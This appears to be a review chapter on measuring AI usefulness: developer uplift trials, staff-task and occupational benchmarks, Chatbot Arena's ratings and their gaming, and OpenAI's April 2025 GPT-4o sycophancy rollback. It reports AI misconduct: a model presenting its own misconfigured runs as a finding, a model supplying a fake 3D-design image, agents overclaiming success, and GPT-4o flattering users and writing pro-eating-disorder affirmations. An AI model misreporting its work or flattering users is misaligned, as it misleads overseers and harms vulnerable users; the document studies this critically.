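A minus sign means that tasks took less time with AI. For the returning developers, a task that would have taken 100 minutes took about 82. METR calls this "a speedup of -18%", which is easy to misread. Their estimate had gone from a slowdown to a speedup of about the same size, but a review called *Vibe Coding* (2026) describes it as "essentially unchanged".

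Both new intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference in either group. The change between the trials, from +19% to −18%, is harder to attribute to chance. It is about 2.3 standard errors, assuming the two estimates are independent and the intervals are 95% intervals. However, the ten programmers who returned may not be typical of the original 16.

METR doesn't trust these estimates and thinks the true gain is probably larger. Tools such as Claude Code, which can carry out a whole programming task with little supervision, had spread during 2025. More developers now refused to do half of their work without AI, which kept some of those keenest on AI out of the trial. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% told METR in a survey that they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One compared doing so to crossing a city on foot after getting used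 to taking an Uber. Another said they avoided any task that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without.

Withholding tasks in this way can hide most of the benefit. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours by hand. AI makes no difference to six of them but cuts the other four to half an hour each. All ten would take 20 hours without AI and 14 with it, a saving of 30%. If the developer submits only the first six, the measured saving will be zero. If they also submit two of the other four, it will be 19%.

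METR also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to accept the restriction. Some didn't finish tasks once they learned they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If people mainly abandoned the slowest tasks, the remaining tasks without AI would have been unusually quick, which would make AI look less useful than it was. The times were also less reliable, because developers often did something else while an AI agent was working and then had to guess how long they had spent on the original task.

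A weakness of METR's argument is that it depends partly on developers' beliefs about where AI helps, which the first trial showed can be badly wrong. The estimate is too low if developers withhold the tasks where AI really helps most, but the bias could be small if they withhold tasks where they only imagine that it helps. However, a task that takes 20 hours by hand and 2 with AI would be hard to misjudge, and developers had had several more months to learn where AI was useful. METR is probably right about the direction of the bias, but it can't determine the size of the bias from its data, which it calls "very weak evidence" for how much the gain has grown.

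METR could randomise developers instead of individual tasks, assigning each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. Developers would then have no reason to pick tasks according to whether AI could help. But even fewer would agree to give up AI for a whole trial, and the trial would need more participants to detect the same effect. METR has also considered shorter trials with higher pay, which might persuade more developers to accept the restriction.

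### Surveys and output counts

Surveys don't require anyone to stop using AI. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and managers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When METR asked how much more valuable respondents' work had become, the median answer was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording of the question.

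Speed and value differ partly because AI changes which tasks people choose to do. METR gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard for their data. If the dashboard takes one hour instead of 20, the researcher has done the task 20 times as fast, but they would never have built it without AI, and it may add little to the project. In *Task Substitution and Uplift*, METR therefore separates the gain on the tasks people did before AI, the gain on the tasks they do now, and the gain in value.

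The survey answers are probably too high. In the first trial, developers overestimated AI's effect by about 40 percentage points. METR's own staff, who knew about that result, gave the lowest answers of any group, although they may have been overcorrecting. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. Two had public work that METR could inspect, and it was confident that both had exaggerated. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and those with strong opinions about AI may have been more likely to reply.

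Another approach is to measure how much code programmers produce. Anthropic reported that its contributors were adding eight times as much code a day as before AI. In METR's *Notes* in July 2026, METR's Thomas Kwa argued that, under standard economic assumptions, this implies that AI coding tools at least double the productivity of individual researchers there. A doubling would be a very large gain, but far less than the eightfold increase in code might suggest.

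When programmers produce more code, their colleagues also have more to check. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) analysed records of 300 million work events at 718 firms that had adopted AI coding tools at different times. The tools made programmers more productive at writing code, but the firms' software output didn't rise to match. With AI agents, reviews took longer and involved more comments, and more of the code needed revision. *Vibe Coding* describes a similar pattern in data from the company Faros AI on 22,000 developers, where review time and bugs per developer grew several times faster than individual output.

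These findings fit well with the maintainers' rejections. They also show extra work for reviewers, which METR's trials could miss because they counted the time a developer spent on a task, including any changes after review, but not the reviewer's time. A developer could therefore finish sooner while a reviewer spent longer. The firm data have a weakness that the trials avoid, because the firms chose when to adopt AI, and early adopters may have differed from the rest in other ways.

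### Comparing two models

In November 2026, METR published *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, a pilot study that did not require anyone to work without AI. Every participant had the same task, which was to speed up a script for fine-tuning a model (training it further for a particular use). METR randomly assigned each participant one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours of active working time.

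People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight. This is a 1.8-fold speed-up (8 ÷ 4.4) in working time, not in how fast their final scripts ran.

The design avoids several of the problems in the follow-up trial. Everyone gets a capable model, so people who dislike working without AI have little reason to stay away. Everyone has the same task, so nobody can hold back the work that suits AI best. The design also counts only active human time, so it matters less if someone leaves a model to work unattended for a while.

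This comparison is more useful than benchmark scores to a company deciding whether to upgrade, because it estimates how many hours of a person's time the stronger model saves. In Merali's earlier trial with professionals, a stronger model saved time on short office tasks but didn't improve the work. METR's pilot accounted for both time and quality by measuring how quickly people reached a given quality.

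The pilot's result is less general, however, because it covered one fixed task, whereas the first trial covered hundreds of jobs that developers needed to do. A script's running time is also unusually easy to measure, and a model can test many versions of the script and keep the fastest. People might gain less from the newer model on work where the goal is vague or a maintainer has to approve the style.

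The pilot also does not show how much faster people work with either model than without AI. If Opus 4.6 made people 1.5 times as fast on this task as they would be without AI, Fable 5 would make them 2.7 times as fast (1.5 × 1.8). If Opus 4.6 made no difference, Fable 5 would make them 1.8 times as fast. To measure this, METR would again need people willing to work without AI.

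## Testing models on the work an organisation needs done

An organisation can learn whether a model is useful without asking anyone to give up AI, by giving the model a task from its own staff's workload and deciding whether it would accept the result from an employee. The research group Epoch AI did this in November 2026 with six models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) that none of them met Epoch's standard for an employee. The six included the two models at the top of Epoch's own index of AI capabilities.

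### How the index is built

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. A single benchmark becomes useless for comparing models once they all score close to 100%, so Epoch needed a scale that would outlast any one test. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which resembles one that educational testers use to compare students who sat different exams. The method places each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty on the same scale.

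Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, or how sharply scores rise with capability. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. The table shows WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes differ.

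| Model's capability | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

ARC-AGI separates these three models better, but it stops being useful sooner. By the same formula, a model at 166 would score about 99% on it, leaving almost no room for a better model to score higher.

Epoch estimates all three quantities together, using only benchmark scores. A model therefore ranks high if it does well on benchmarks on which other models score poorly. To fix the scale, Epoch sets an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A ten-point difference is half the gap between those two models, and it doesn't correspond to a fixed change in what a person could get done.

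A single score also hides a model's strengths and weaknesses. In Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Astra scores 166 on the overall index to Fable 5.1's 164, but 164 to Fable's 167 on software engineering. A software company that chose Astra for its overall score might be choosing the wrong model.

If all 41 benchmarks provide clearly worded questions, the index can't show how a model copes with a vague one.

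### Epoch's own tasks

The staff-task test grew out of an experiment by Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI. In *How close is AI to taking my job?*, Ho proposed picking tasks that people regularly do at work, trying AI on them, and repeating this as models improve. The AI agents he tried in February 2026 failed every task, though he expected that to change by the end of the decade.

Epoch then widened the experiment to other people's jobs. In a first round in October, it gave six models 11 tasks from five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of research projects (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model received roughly the information a new employee would get, and its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

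In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Epoch scored the models' work against a rubric listing what it would expect from an employee who did the same task. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over to the model. The highest-scoring models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

Hong and colleagues say that Epoch would have rejected every one of these results, or sent it back for changes, if an employee had submitted it, so an average of 65% doesn't mean that AI could do 65% of Epoch's work. The models may also have met mostly the easier requirements. Even a much higher average could leave few finished tasks. For example, if a report has 20 requirements and a model has an independent 95% chance of meeting each one, it meets all 20 only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰).

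The models did best on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis, and worst where they had to use judgement. They could suggest promising research topics but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. In one pilot experiment, Astra was testing other models but set their limit on text length too low, so 22% of runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style but still produced a cluttered chart, while an Epoch designer given the same task made a simple one. Models with downloadable weights struggled even with well-defined tasks.

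Astra's mistake is the more worrying of the two because readers would notice the false finding only if they checked how the experiment was set up, whereas anyone can see that a chart is cluttered.

Epoch's standard is well suited to deciding whether to hand a task over to a model, but it is less useful for judging whether a model can help with the task. A draft that meets 65% of the requirements might save an employee hours or, as METR's first trial with programmers showed, take more time than it saves.

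The standard may also put models at a disadvantage, since employees can usually ask questions and revise a first draft. Employees' first drafts might fall short too, like the human-written code that METR's maintainers rejected. A fair comparison would have graders mark drafts from employees and models without knowing the source of each.

Another difficulty is that Epoch removes tasks once AI can do them. It dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Counting it as a twelfth task with full marks would have raised an average of 65% to 68%. This small difference will grow if Epoch keeps removing tasks, and scores could then stay low even as AI takes over more and more of the work.

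### Work from many occupations

Epoch's results come from a single employer that specialises in AI research. GDPval, a benchmark OpenAI introduced in 2025, covers many occupations. Its human experts compare pieces of work, such as reports and presentations, and say which is better.

Expert graders often disagree. According to Justified Posteriors, an economics podcast, two graders preferred the same piece only about 70% of the time. If every comparison were equally divisive, that would mean about 82% of experts preferred one version and 18% the other (0.82² + 0.18² ≈ 0.70). Some of the disagreement probably comes from carelessness, but some must come from taste. A manager who shares the minority's taste would be worse off with the version most experts prefer.

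Expert graders are expensive, so OpenAI also built an automated grader. It agrees with experts about 5 percentage points less often than experts agree with each other. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* quotes OpenAI's statement that it is "not a full substitute for industry expert graders".

The Center tests models on the Remote Labor Index, a set of 240 freelance projects, and has its own reason to distrust automated graders. In one project, GPT-5.5 supplied a fake image of a 3D design. To catch this, a grader had to open the design file and inspect the shapes, which a model can't do if it can't operate the software.

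Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, set a stricter standard in their 2026 benchmark, Agents' Last Exam, in which a system passes an assignment only if its work is correct and complete. More than 250 professionals in 55 industries contributed 1,490 assignments that would take a person hours to weeks, such as preparing a legal filing or designing a part for manufacture. The best system, OpenAI's Codex tool with GPT-5.5, passed 26.2% of all assignments and 8.6% of the hardest, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.7 passed none of the hardest.

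The pass rate would be very different with partial credit. A system that met each of ten independent requirements 87% of the time would pass only a quarter of its assignments. All-or-nothing marking makes sense for a legal filing, where one missing document can make the whole filing fail, but it understates the system's usefulness for a financial model that an analyst will check anyway.

Both of those models are also out of date, and results of this kind are changing quickly. On the Remote Labor Index, the best success rate rose from 2.5% to 16% in eight months, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Fable 5 achieved the newer rate on only 218 of the 240 projects, because the US government restricted access to it before it could attempt the rest. If it had failed the other 22, its rate would still have been 14.6%. But progress isn't uniform,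 and Gemini 3 Pro's success rate was only 1.25%, lower than that of much older systems.

### What realistic assignments leave out

These tests are far closer to paid work than multiple-choice questions are. But in a February 2026 report for Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham concluded that the tasks in such benchmarks are "too self-contained" to show that AI could automate whole jobs.

Benchmark assignments leave out unclear requests. Suppose a manager asks for "something on costs for Thursday's meeting". A good employee would find out who is coming, which costs they care about, and whether they were unhappy with last year's report. In a benchmark assignment, someone has already answered those questions. Epoch's test is more realistic here, because the models had to find what they needed in roughly the material a new employee would get. But no human help was available, so a model would have gained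 nothing by asking a sensible question.

These tests also leave out revision. In real work, a manager reads the draft, realises she wanted something else, and says so. A model that writes a slightly worse first draft but responds well to comments might be more useful. Experiments on long conversations, in which models stuck with their early answers, suggest that responding well to comments is a different ability from completing a full set of instructions. One of the hosts of Justified Posteriors argues more broadly that even if AI can write the report, much of office work consists of coordinating with other people.

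Responsibility is harder still to test. If an employee's legal filing misses a deadline, the firm may lose the client and the employee may lose the job, but nobody faces such consequences when a model fails a benchmark task. GDPval does provide some evidence about serious mistakes. Of the tasks that the AI lost, 2.7% involved a catastrophic error, such as insulting a customer or recommending fraud. At that rate, a model that lost 500 of 1,000 tasks would make about 13 or 14 such errors. A company and its customers would want to know that number as well as how often the model wins.

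### Whose work the tests cover

In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) criticise the benchmarks GDPval and Agents' Last Exam for choosing fields of work by their share of the economy or from O*NET, an American classification of occupations. They argue that a test of the strongest models should cover the fields where those models will matter most. Their benchmark, GDPx, has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, law and quantitative trading, and deliberately leaves out government and real estate.

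This choice is reasonable for GDPx's purpose, which is to track the strongest models. But a tenant disputing a deposit deduction deals with a landlord and perhaps a public office, so GDPx leaves out the two fields that matter most to them. The older approach might not help the tenant either, because GDP largely excludes unpaid work at home and disputing one's own deposit is not an occupation.

Kan and colleagues add that Fable 5.2 is already too expensive for many tasks. A ranking by quality ignores price. In June 2026, the testing company Artificial Analysis found that Fable 5, the leading model on its AA-Briefcase benchmark, cost more than $31 per task on average, while DeepSeek V4 Flash, at the other extreme, cost about four cents. A law firm may not mind paying $31 for a contract review, but a tenant might. An evaluator serving the tenant should find the best help available for a few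 cents.

Another way to choose tasks is to look at what people already use AI for. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that near-daily use of AI has more than doubled, and that Epoch has built a tool for exploring ChatGPT use from data about 8.3 million messages. Hong and colleagues point out that benchmarks tend to contain tasks that are easy to grade. This matters for requests such as help with language, where Schaeffer's team found that most benchmarks predict people's preferences poorly.

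Usage data could supply weights for the different parts of a benchmark. The figures in this example are invented:

| Kind of request | Share of use | Model A succeeds | Model B succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 60% | 70% | 75% |
| Everyday advice | 30% | 70% | 75% |
| Coding | 10% | 95% | 80% |
| Average, all kinds equal | | 78.3% | 76.7% |
| Average, weighted by use | | 72.5% | 75.5% |

Model A scores higher if each kind of request counts equally, but Model B is better for the typical request. Model A's lead would be even larger on a benchmark with mostly coding questions.

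Weighting by use has problems of its own. Someone may ask for dinner ideas every evening and about an eviction notice once in their life, but the eviction notice matters more. Message counts give the most weight to the heaviest users and none to people who gave up on chatbots or never tried one. People also learn not to ask for things a model does badly, so usage data can miss needs the model fails to meet. To find those needs, researchers have to talk to people about their work and lives, as Liao and Xiao propose.

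### Do users still matter when agents work alone?

All the tests in this section score a model that works without help. One could conclude that users no longer matter and that the model-alone score is the one that counts. In ChatBench, people lost marks because they left out facts or ignored correct answers, and they have far fewer chances to do either when an agent takes an assignment and returns a finished product.

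Epoch's test measures the model's unaided work, so the objection is right about joint performance. An organisation needs that measurement when it is deciding whether to hand over a whole task. The test is still human-centred in that its tasks and standard come from people who need the work done. Even when an agent works without help, people set the task, judge the result and are affected by it.

Setting the task arguably matters more with an agent than with a chatbot, because a misunderstanding can go uncorrected for much longer. A chatbot user can correct a misguided reply within seconds of seeing it. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, Astra scored 72.6% and took roughly 40 minutes per task, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Someone who returns to an agent after that long may find that it has updated the wrong customer records.

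That person must then notice that the records are wrong. Agents' own reports aren't a reliable guide, as Astra's misread experiment shows. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe a test in which agents tried to discover a machine-learning technique as good as one in a recent human-written paper they had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, despite thousands of dollars' worth of computing. According to the article's subtitle, AI can't yet automate AI R&D but will claim that it can.

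An agent that makes fewer mistakes can do more damage if its mistakes are harder to spot. Suppose 20% of Agent A's reports contain a serious error and reviewers catch 90% of those errors. Then 2% of its reports go out with a serious error (0.2 × 0.1). Only 10% of Agent B's reports contain a serious error, but the errors are subtle and reviewers catch half of them, so 5% of its reports go out with one (0.1 × 0.5). Agent A would be safer to use, even though Agent B would score higher on a benchmark of unaided work. To compare the agents with review included, an evaluator could give reviewers reports from both that contain known errors, then record how many of the errors they catch and how long it takes.

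The objection is strongest where a program can check the result and a failure harms nobody. Epoch also tests models on Slay the Spire, a strategy video game. Mantell and Stewart report that Astra won 98% of runs at the basic difficulty. At the hardest difficulty, it won 17%, compared with an estimated 85% for top human players. The game's rules determine whether a run is won, so neither the win rates nor the comparison with human players requires asking a user.

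A program can check some office work. If it can confirm that two sets of accounts match, a company has little reason to study how people react to the result. Epoch's basic charts are close to this kind of work, but Fable 5.1 gets them right only "most of the time", so someone still has to check each chart before it goes out. How much effort that takes depends on the person as well as the model.

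## User approval as the score: Chatbot Arena and the GPT-4o update of April 2025

The simplest way to bring people into an evaluation is to ask them which answer they like better. Chatbot Arena, a public website, ranks models by millions of such votes. In April 2025, OpenAI also relied on its users' approval, both to train an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and to decide whether to release it. It withdrew the update within days because the model had started to flatter people and encourage their bad ideas.

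### How votes become a ranking

Chatbot Arena began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and is now a company called Arena. A visitor types any request and receives two answers, each from a different unnamed model. The visitor votes for one answer or declares a tie, and only then sees the models' names. Votes on models whose names are visible don't count towards the ranking, according to Arena's *FAQ*. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues) reported more than 240,000 votes after the first months. By 22 November 2026, Arena's text ranking had 9,241,799 votes on 427 models (Arena, 2026).

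A simple count of wins would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents. Arena therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method for paired comparisons that resembles the Elo ratings of chess players. Every model has a rating R, and the chance that model A beats model B depends on the difference between their ratings:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Suppose A has 1,500 points and B has 1,400. The exponent is −100/400, or −0.25, and 10 to that power is 0.56. A should therefore win 1/(1 + 0.56) of the votes, or about 64%. Arena starts from the votes instead and finds the ratings that make those votes most likely.

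This lets Arena rank models that voters have never compared directly. If model A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, A leads C by 200 and should win about 76% of votes against it. The calculation assumes that voters who prefer A to B and B to C will also prefer A to C, which is true of most individuals but not always of a group.

Leads at the top of the leaderboard are small. In November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was first with 1,527 points and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was eighth with 1,502. With that gap, Carbon should win only about 54% of votes between the two. Over 10,000 votes, the margin of error would be about one percentage point, so Carbon's lead could be statistically clear even though nearly half the votes went to Fable.

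The ranking also covers only what its voters ask about and can judge. Fable 5 and the older Opus 4.6 were effectively tied, with 1,504 and 1,503 points, but in METR's pilot study people worked nearly twice as fast with Fable 5 as with Opus 4.6. Both findings may be right, since either model may be good enough for an everyday question. However, a research team that chose between them by their Arena ratings would miss a large difference.

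### What length and tone do to votes

In 2024, Arena's staff wanted to know why the small model GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Anthropic's Claude models so low. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, suspected that voters were rewarding the way answers looked. They added four features to the rating calculation: an answer's length and its numbers of headings, lists and bold phrases. They measured the difference in length as

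Z = (L_A − L_B) / (L_A + L_B)

where L is the number of tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. An answer of 520 tokens against one of 500 gives a Z of 0.02, while 40 against 20 gives 0.33, because the same 20 extra tokens are far more noticeable in a short answer. The calculation then estimates how much each feature helps an answer to win, and rates the models as if their answers had been alike in these respects.

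Length mattered most. With the correction, GPT-4o-mini dropped below most of the leading models of the time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose to share first place on difficult requests. But discounting length can also discount some real quality. For example, an answer to a mathematics problem that shows its reasoning is longer and also more likely to be right. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and hope to run randomised trials to measure the effect of length itself.

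Tone has an effect as well. In an April 2025 analysis, Arena used a Gemini model to label the tone of answers from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, as a model with a 100-point lead would. Neutral answers lost to every other tone except mildly negative. Very negative answers did surprisingly well, probably because some visitors ask a chatbot to insult them for fun. These are correlations too, and cheerful answers may have been better in other ways. But when Arena corrected for tone, emojis and formatting together, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, and the more restrained Claude 3.7 rose.

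Arena said Meta "should have made it clearer" that the experimental version was a model customised "to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena then added the version that people could download. Until then, developers who chose Llama 4 for its rank were relying on votes for a different model.

### Private tests and the best score

Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Arena's rules favoured a few large companies. They examined data on 2 million votes and 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. Companies could enter unreleased models under code names, see the scores, and release only the one that did best. Singh and colleagues counted 27 such models from Meta and 10 from Google entered between January and March 2025.

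Picking the highest of several scores inflates the result, even if the models are identical. After 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a rating has a standard error of roughly 6 points. The best of ten identical copies will therefore score about 10 points too high on average, and the best of 27 about 13. Singh and colleagues tested this on a small scale by entering the same model twice under different names. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them.

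Arena replied that the confidence intervals of the two scores overlap, so the gap was ordinary noise. That is correct, but a company that can choose which score to publish benefits from such noise. The two sides also disagree about how much. Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another. Arena points out that such figures depend on how much the simulated variants differ, which Singh's team chose. Arena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrive. The calculation above gives about 14 points for 50 identical copies, so Arena's figure is plausible if the gain comes from luck alone.

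New votes can't remove an advantage that a model has because voters really do prefer it. Singh and colleagues also entered two different versions of another model. Their own tests had rated the versions about equally good, but they scored 1,097 and 1,059, a gap of about 2.2 standard errors, which is harder to put down to chance. Arena considers this kind of selection useful because it helps companies find their best model. It does if voters' taste is a good guide to quality, but if voters like length and cheerfulness for their own sake, companies will end up releasing models that give longer and more cheerful answers.

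Willison was disappointed that Arena's first reply did not address this incentive. Arena stressed that it published scores only for models that companies released, but Willison complained that companies could quietly drop the others. The public then never learns how many models a company tested to get a high score.

Companies also receive data from the site, which they can use for training. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of it and Google 19.2%, together about as much as all 124 models with downloadable weights. To test how much such data help, they trained versions of a model on different mixtures. With no Arena data, the model won 23.5% of comparisons on ArenaHard, a fixed test built from Arena requests. When Arena data made up 70% of the mixture, it won 49.9%. Its performance on other tasks improved little. Arena objects that ArenaHard has only 500 items and uses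 a language model as judge, so the result doesn't show how far a model would rise in the live ranking. The result is still good evidence that a model can learn to do well on the kind of request Arena users make without improving much on other tasks.

Both sides had an interest in the outcome. Several of Singh's team worked at Cohere, whose models Arena ranked, and the team began the study because they believed one of those models was appearing too rarely. Arena answered that any company could test as many variants as its capacity allowed, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025 alone. But Singh and colleagues found no private tests by university laboratories, which suggests that some developers didn't know about the option or lacked the resources to use it.

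### Arena in 2026

Arena has since adopted some of the critics' five recommendations. The table compares all five with Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, and the updated version, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*.

| Recommendation in 2025 | Arena's rule in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every score permanently, including those of private variants | The company gets the scores of unreleased models privately |
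| Limit private variants, for example to three at a time | Companies may test several, as far as capacity allows |
| Retire the same share of open and closed models | Arena decides, for reasons such as a newer version or a cheaper and better rival |
| Show models most often where the ranking is least certain | Released models usually have equal chances, with adjustments for accuracy and user experience |
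| List every retired model | A public list records them |

A company that wants its score listed before the model's public release must now confirm in writing that it will release the model that was tested. Ordinary anonymous tests don't require this. Arena also marks a score as preliminary until the released model has enough new votes. The new votes correct for scores that were high by luck, but companies can still pick the variant that voters like best and keep the other scores private.

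Arena also filters its votes. LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, from the second half of 2025, describes removing votes from people with odd voting patterns and from conversations in which a visitor tried to make a model reveal its name. Another filter limits how often the same request can count, which discards about 10% of votes. In November 2025, Arena added separate rankings for eight occupational fields and one for expert-level requests, which make up only 5.5% of the total. A lawyer can now look up how models do on legal requests, although the voters don't have to be lawyers.

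Constantin (2026) reports in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that Arena's paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue by June. Investors valued the company at $3.1 billion in October, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). Arena calls itself a neutral third party, but its customers include companies whose models it ranks. Outsiders can use its published code and data samples to check parts of the ranking, but not the unpublished scores.

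Along with its new funding, Arena introduced a ranking for behaviour that a voter might not notice. According to the Chinese news report *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (IT之家, 2026), the ranking tracks whether models do things nobody asked for, attribute statements to the wrong source, or claim to have finished a task when they haven't. Several OpenAI models were near the top of the first version, while Claude Opus 5.5 was sixth. The order was different in the text ranking, where Anthropic's models filled most of the places from fifth to tenth.

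Scale AI, which supplies training data, runs a rival ranking in which people compare answers during their own conversations. According to the company's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*, the ranking corrects for length and formatting, and also for loading time, since people may favour whichever answer appears first.

*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues more broadly that such rankings measure how persuasive typical users find the answers to typical questions, rather than how models perform over long tasks with real consequences. The tie between Fable 5 and Opus 4.6 supports the point about long tasks. The claim about persuasiveness is stronger than the evidence justifies, because visitors who ask for a birthday poem or a shorter email can judge whether the answer is good.

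### Whose preferences count

Arena describes its voters as AI enthusiasts, students, researchers, developers and everyday users. They choose to take part and can vote as often as they like, so the ranking gives most weight to people who enjoy testing chatbots. Paid annotators don't solve this problem, because, as Ziems and colleagues note, annotators bring their own standpoint to their ratings, and a manager or client often decides which values they should apply.

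Kirk and colleagues (2024) studied such differences in PRISM, a dataset that links ratings of chatbot answers to the people who gave them. Participants from many countries described their background and what they wanted from a chatbot, then talked to several unnamed models, sometimes about values or controversial subjects, and rated the replies. When the researchers recalculated the results for different groups of participants, they found that the preferred models depended on who was included. The models in PRISM are now old, but researchers still cannot check for such differences if they collect votes without recording who cast them.

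Newer work has found similar divisions. In HUMAINE, a study of people in Britain and the United States, preferences differed most by age, and some models' ranks changed considerably from one age group to another. *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) found that people in several countries varied more in the answers they wanted than leading models varied in the answers they gave. This lack of variety is a problem for any method that asks people to choose between two answers. If both answers to a question about family duties take the same individualistic view, someone who disagrees can vote only for the one they dislike less.

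Averaging can hide such disagreement completely. In this invented example, two groups of voters compare models A and B:

| Voters | Share of all voters | Votes for A | A's lead in rating points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 60% | 90% | 382 |
| Group 2 | 40% | 20% | −241 |
| Everyone | 100% | 62% | 85 |

The overall lead of 85 points makes A look moderately better, which is true for neither group. The lead also depends on each group's share of the votes. If Group 2 cast 70% of them, B would lead by 63 points, even though the voters' preferences and the models were unchanged.

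Suppose a third of voters rank three models in the order A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Two-thirds of voters then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. The Bradley-Terry model can't represent circular preferences, so it gives A, B and C the same rating and predicts an even split for every pair. Someone looking at the ratings would conclude that voters see no difference between the models, even though every voter has clear preferences.

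Separate ratings for each group would reveal the disagreement but require far more votes. A result from 1,000 votes has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, compared with about 10 points for a group that cast only 100 of them. People within a group also disagree with one another.

How a company should handle disagreement depends on what people disagree about. If some like short answers and others long ones, it can let each user choose. That doesn't work when a request affects someone else, such as a request for help with a message meant to frighten a former partner. The sender may rate the answer highly, but the person who receives the message doesn't get to rate it.

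### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI described what went wrong with its update in two posts. The shorter one, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, appeared within days of the release, and a fuller one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), followed on 2 May.

*The User Is Always… a Genius!* defines sycophancy as a model's tendency to side with its user even when the user's view is false, unethical or harmful. In one example from the article, someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations to celebrate feeling dizzy with hunger, and it supplied them, including "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger". OpenAI found that the updated model also confirmed people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

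The update changed how OpenAI trained the model. In the last stage of training, the model writes answers, the system scores them with several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe and whether users like it, and the model becomes more likely to write the kind of answer that scored well. OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and gave it more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

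An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. A user shares a weak business plan. An honest answer scores 8 for quality and 5 for approval, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. If approval makes up 10% of the reward and quality the rest, the honest answer gets the higher reward, 7.7 to 6.3. At 40%, the flattering answer does, 7.2 to 6.8. The two answers tie when approval makes up one-third, so a modest change in the weights can reverse which answer the model learns to give.

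OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and doesn't report a test that removed one change at a time. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal is a likely cause, because user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses", but nobody outside the company can tell how much it contributed.

OpenAI then reviewed the update in several ways:

- Automated tests of such things as mathematics, coding, chat and personality "generally looked good".
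- In a trial with a small number of users, known as an A/B test, people seemed to like the new model. OpenAI looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use.
- Staff who specialise in the model's behaviour talked to it at length. Some said that it felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but none of them explicitly reported sycophancy.
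- The safety tests that could stop a release looked mainly for direct harm by malicious users. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time.

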